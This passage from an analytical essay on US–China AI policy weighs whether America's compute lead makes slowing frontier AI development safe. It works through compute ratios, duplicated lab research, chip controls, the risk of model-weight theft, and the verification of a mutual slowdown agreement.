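The second part is about how much AI each country could use. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument a year earlier, comparing AI systems to "virtual employees" whose number depends on a country's chips. Parrack thinks the United States could field several AI defenders against every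 Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI workers everywhere else.

The 17-to-one ratio assumes that the United States needs to match China's research only once, but several American companies do separate research and keep their results secret. The table shows what happens if four of them each match China's half unit, and if the American advantage in compute is smaller than nine to one.

| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Ratio left for use, if the US matches China once | Ratio left for use, if four companies each match China |
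|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 7 | 13 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 3 | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The United States keeps a large advantage in compute use even if its lead is seven to one, as Epoch AI estimates, or five to one, which allows for some Chinese use of rented chips. Duplicated research matters much more when the compute lead is small.

Parrack's argument is harder to defend if China pools its compute and American companies do not. If the best American laboratory had a tenth of the country's compute, or 0.9 units, and spent half of it on research, it would have 0.45 units for research. A Chinese national project with 0.5 units would have slightly more. American companies together would still have far more, but they could not easily combine it. China has not pooled its compute, and moving chips from its companies into one project would be disruptive, so Washington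 would probably have some warning.

The argument also depends on chip controls. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes what would happen if Washington bargained its controls away or enforced them strictly, but treats something in between as more likely. If the United States slowed its research and also sold China large numbers of good chips, it would give up both speed and the compute lead that was supposed to make slowing down safe.

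Whether or not American companies slow down, a Chinese agency could eliminate much of the lead overnight by stealing the weights of the best American model. Parrack says American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state, and that pacing would give them time to do so. This is a good argument for a slowdown in which companies improve their security, as Anthropic says it is doing. A company that slowed down without improving its security would give rivals time to catch up and remain vulnerable to theft.

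Extra compute cannot always replace a better model. Seventeen times as many AI workers would greatly help an economy or a research programme, but in cybersecurity a single more capable model might find a flaw that thousands of weaker copies miss. Most of the spare compute would belong to private companies with customers to serve, so Washington could not simply redirect it to defence. The compute lead makes a moderate slowdown tolerable as long as American models stay at least level with Chinese ones, but it would offer much less security if American models fell clearly behind.

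### When both countries slow

If the United States and China slowed down equally, the American lead would last longer. A capability gap that takes China six months to close at full speed would take a year at half speed. An agreement to do this could therefore give Amodei his extra year or two without weakening the United States' position against China.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it refuses a deal. The American lead in compute makes that threat more credible. But China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as more chips for medicine and industry, and each concession would reduce the advantage that lets the United States slow down without losing its lead. Neither country yet has a reliable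 way to check that the other has slowed down.

Governments can prepare for an agreement to slow AI development without slowing down first. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to build the capacity for an internationally coordinated slowdown. In response, the Institute for Progress recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop ways of verifying compliance, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the same problem. Britain could contribute a great deal through its AI Security Institute, and it would risk very little because it has no frontier developer to hold back.
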